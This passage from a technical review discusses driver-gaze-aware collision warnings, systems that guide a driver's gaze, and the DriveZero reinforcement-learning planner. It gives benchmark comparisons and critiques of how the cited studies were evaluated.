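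The usual system warns when the car ahead is closer than a distance that allows for the driver's reaction time and for sudden braking. It takes no account of whether the driver is watching. Biswas and colleagues assume that drivers who look away imagine the car ahead continuing at the speed they last saw. Their simpler method adds a term for the error in that belief:

$$D=v\,t_r+\frac{v^2}{2a}-\frac{u^2}{2b}+\alpha(\hat u-u)$$

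$D$ is the warning distance, $v$ is the car's own speed and $u$ is the speed of the car ahead. The reaction time is $t_r$, $a$ and $b$ are the two cars' maximum braking rates, $\hat u$ is the speed the driver last saw, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The paper prints the braking terms as $v/2a^2$ and $u/2b^2$, which don't have units of distance, so implementations should use the form above.

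Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second when the driver looks down at a phone, and the car ahead slows to 14. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, braking at 6 metres per second squared and an $\alpha$ of 2 seconds, the usual warning distance is 47 metres. The driver still believes the car ahead is travelling at 20, so the new term adds 12 metres. At a closing speed of 6 metres per second, the warning comes two seconds earlier.

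When a driver is watching the car ahead, the new term is zero and the warning distance stays the same, so the formula alone can't remove needless warnings to attentive drivers. An engineer would also have to shorten the basic distance, which is less risky once distracted drivers get extra time.

Their other method uses a neural network to forecast how all the vehicles will move. While the driver isn't looking at a vehicle, the method replaces that vehicle's real movement with movement at constant speed, so that the forecast reflects what the driver believes.

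Biswas and colleagues tested both methods on 60 of the recorded warnings, 32 of them with a distracted driver, and conclude that considering the driver's attention "may lead to" fewer false alarms and better timing. No driver received the new warnings, so the test couldn't measure whether people would brake sooner or crash less. The correct answers came from three observers who were told to take the driver's attention into account, which favours a system that does the same. Annotators also labelled by hand when the driver was looking at the other vehicle, which a camera in a real car would do less accurately.

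The method uses the driver's actual gaze, not a prediction of where an attentive driver would look. The results are good evidence that gaze tracking may be useful for warnings, but they don't test the gaze predictors described earlier.

### Guiding a driver's gaze

A car could also show drivers where to look. *Saliency-Based Attention Shifting* (2025) proposes this for the moment before a person takes over from an automated car. The system would map the regions related to a hazard and steer the driver's gaze towards them. The proposal relies on another algorithm for the hardest part, which is finding the hazard. Hwu, Levy and colleagues (2021) compared a driving network's heat maps with people's gaze, aiming to let the car and driver communicate without words. They too only propose directing the driver's attention.

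One reason to test such systems before installing them is that a badly placed highlight could draw drivers' eyes off the road. Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022), in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, found this effect with a different kind of alert. They recorded 30 people on public roads in a car that appeared to drive itself. When the car asked them to take over, they first looked away from the road and towards the instrument cluster, although the request was meant to bring their attention back to driving.

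Highlighting the hazard may also not be enough. According to research reviewed by Kotseruba and Tsotsos, novice drivers tend to look at hazards themselves, while experienced drivers look at the cues that come before them. A highlight on the hazard would then appear after an experienced driver had already looked at those cues. Some of the reviewed studies found that novices look at a hazard about as soon as experienced drivers do but take longer to process it and respond. For those novices, a system that draws their eyes to the hazard half a second earlier might make little difference.

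A fair trial would give one group of drivers the highlight, another a plain warning tone, and a third a highlight in an irrelevant place. If the highlight did no better than the tone, the benefit would come from alerting the driver. The trial would also need scenes with a second hazard outside the highlight, because a driver looking at the highlighted area may miss it.

### The case against copying human gaze

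People move their eyes because their vision is sharp only at the fovea. A car with several cameras records everything around it at once, so it has no obvious need to copy human eye movements.

Gaze recordings also miss what drivers notice in peripheral vision. Some studies in Kotseruba and Tsotsos's review suggest that experienced drivers are better at detecting things this way, so their recordings may be less informative than those of less experienced drivers.

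DriveZero, which Wang and a team at Xiaomi's electric-car division presented in September 2026, is the strongest recent evidence that a planner can do well without copying people. Its training has two main steps:

1. A teacher learns by reinforcement learning in a simulator built from recorded traffic. It receives the exact positions of nearby road users and a map instead of camera images. Its reward covers collisions, reaching its goal, traffic rules and comfort.
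2. A student that sees only camera images, the car's own motion and a navigation command learns to reproduce the paths the teacher would take. It proposes 64 paths and picks the one it expects to score highest.

This directly challenges gaze training, because the teacher can learn which objects matter from the consequences of ignoring them. It loses reward if it drives into a cyclist, whether or not a human would have looked at the cyclist.

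On NAVSIM, the test in which a planner produces one four-second path per scene, the best version of DriveZero scored 95.3 and the human driver 94.8. The components show where the lead comes from:

| | No collision | Stays on the road | Time to collision | Progress | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human driver | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
| DriveZero, best version | 99.2 | 99.4 | 97.3 | 92.5 | 95.3 |

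DriveZero scored higher overall because it made more progress, but it did slightly worse on all three safety components. Wang gives examples in which the road ahead is clear and the human hesitates while DriveZero drives on. Some of that hesitation probably wastes time, but some may be caution about something the score doesn't measure.

The human driver's perfect safety scores need the same scepticism. The driver's path comes from the same recording as the other road users' movements, so a collision is almost impossible unless the real drive ended in one. The comparison is therefore poor evidence about which of the two is safer.

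In a smaller experiment in the same report, a student trained on human paths scored 93.92, and one trained on the teacher's paths scored 93.61. The score rose to 94.41 only when the teacher also supplied paths for alternative routes through the same scenes, which no recording contains. The teacher helped by adding these routes, since its paths for the recorded routes were, if anything, slightly less useful than the human's.

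DriveZero still starts its simulated scenes from recordings of human driving. *TerraTransfer++* (2026), published a month later, trains its teacher without recorded paths, starting positions or traffic. It places vehicles at random on real road maps and gives each one a goal 20 to 100 metres ahead.

Human gaze may still be useful. Wang's experiments replace human trajectories but don't test a gaze loss, so they can't show whether one would help. Reinforcement learning can also be combined with human attention, as in AEGIS. And a system that warns drivers will still need to know where they look, however well a car can drive itself.

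Attention training might also help the student in DriveZero. The student learns by imitation from recorded frames and receives the car's speed, so it could pick up the same shortcuts as any other imitator. The teacher may also brake for hazards that the cameras can't see, the mismatch Geiger's lecture describes in CARLA. In HUGSIM, a closed-loop test built from real scenes, the best version completed only 54.5% of its routes on average, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

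DriveZero does provide a stronger baseline for testing gaze training. Much of the evidence for gaze training comes from weak policies trained on an hour or two of human driving, where almost any hint about what matters can help. A more demanding test would add a gaze loss to a student model like DriveZero's and compare its closed-loop collisions with those of students trained on shuffled gaze, a centre map or object masks instead.
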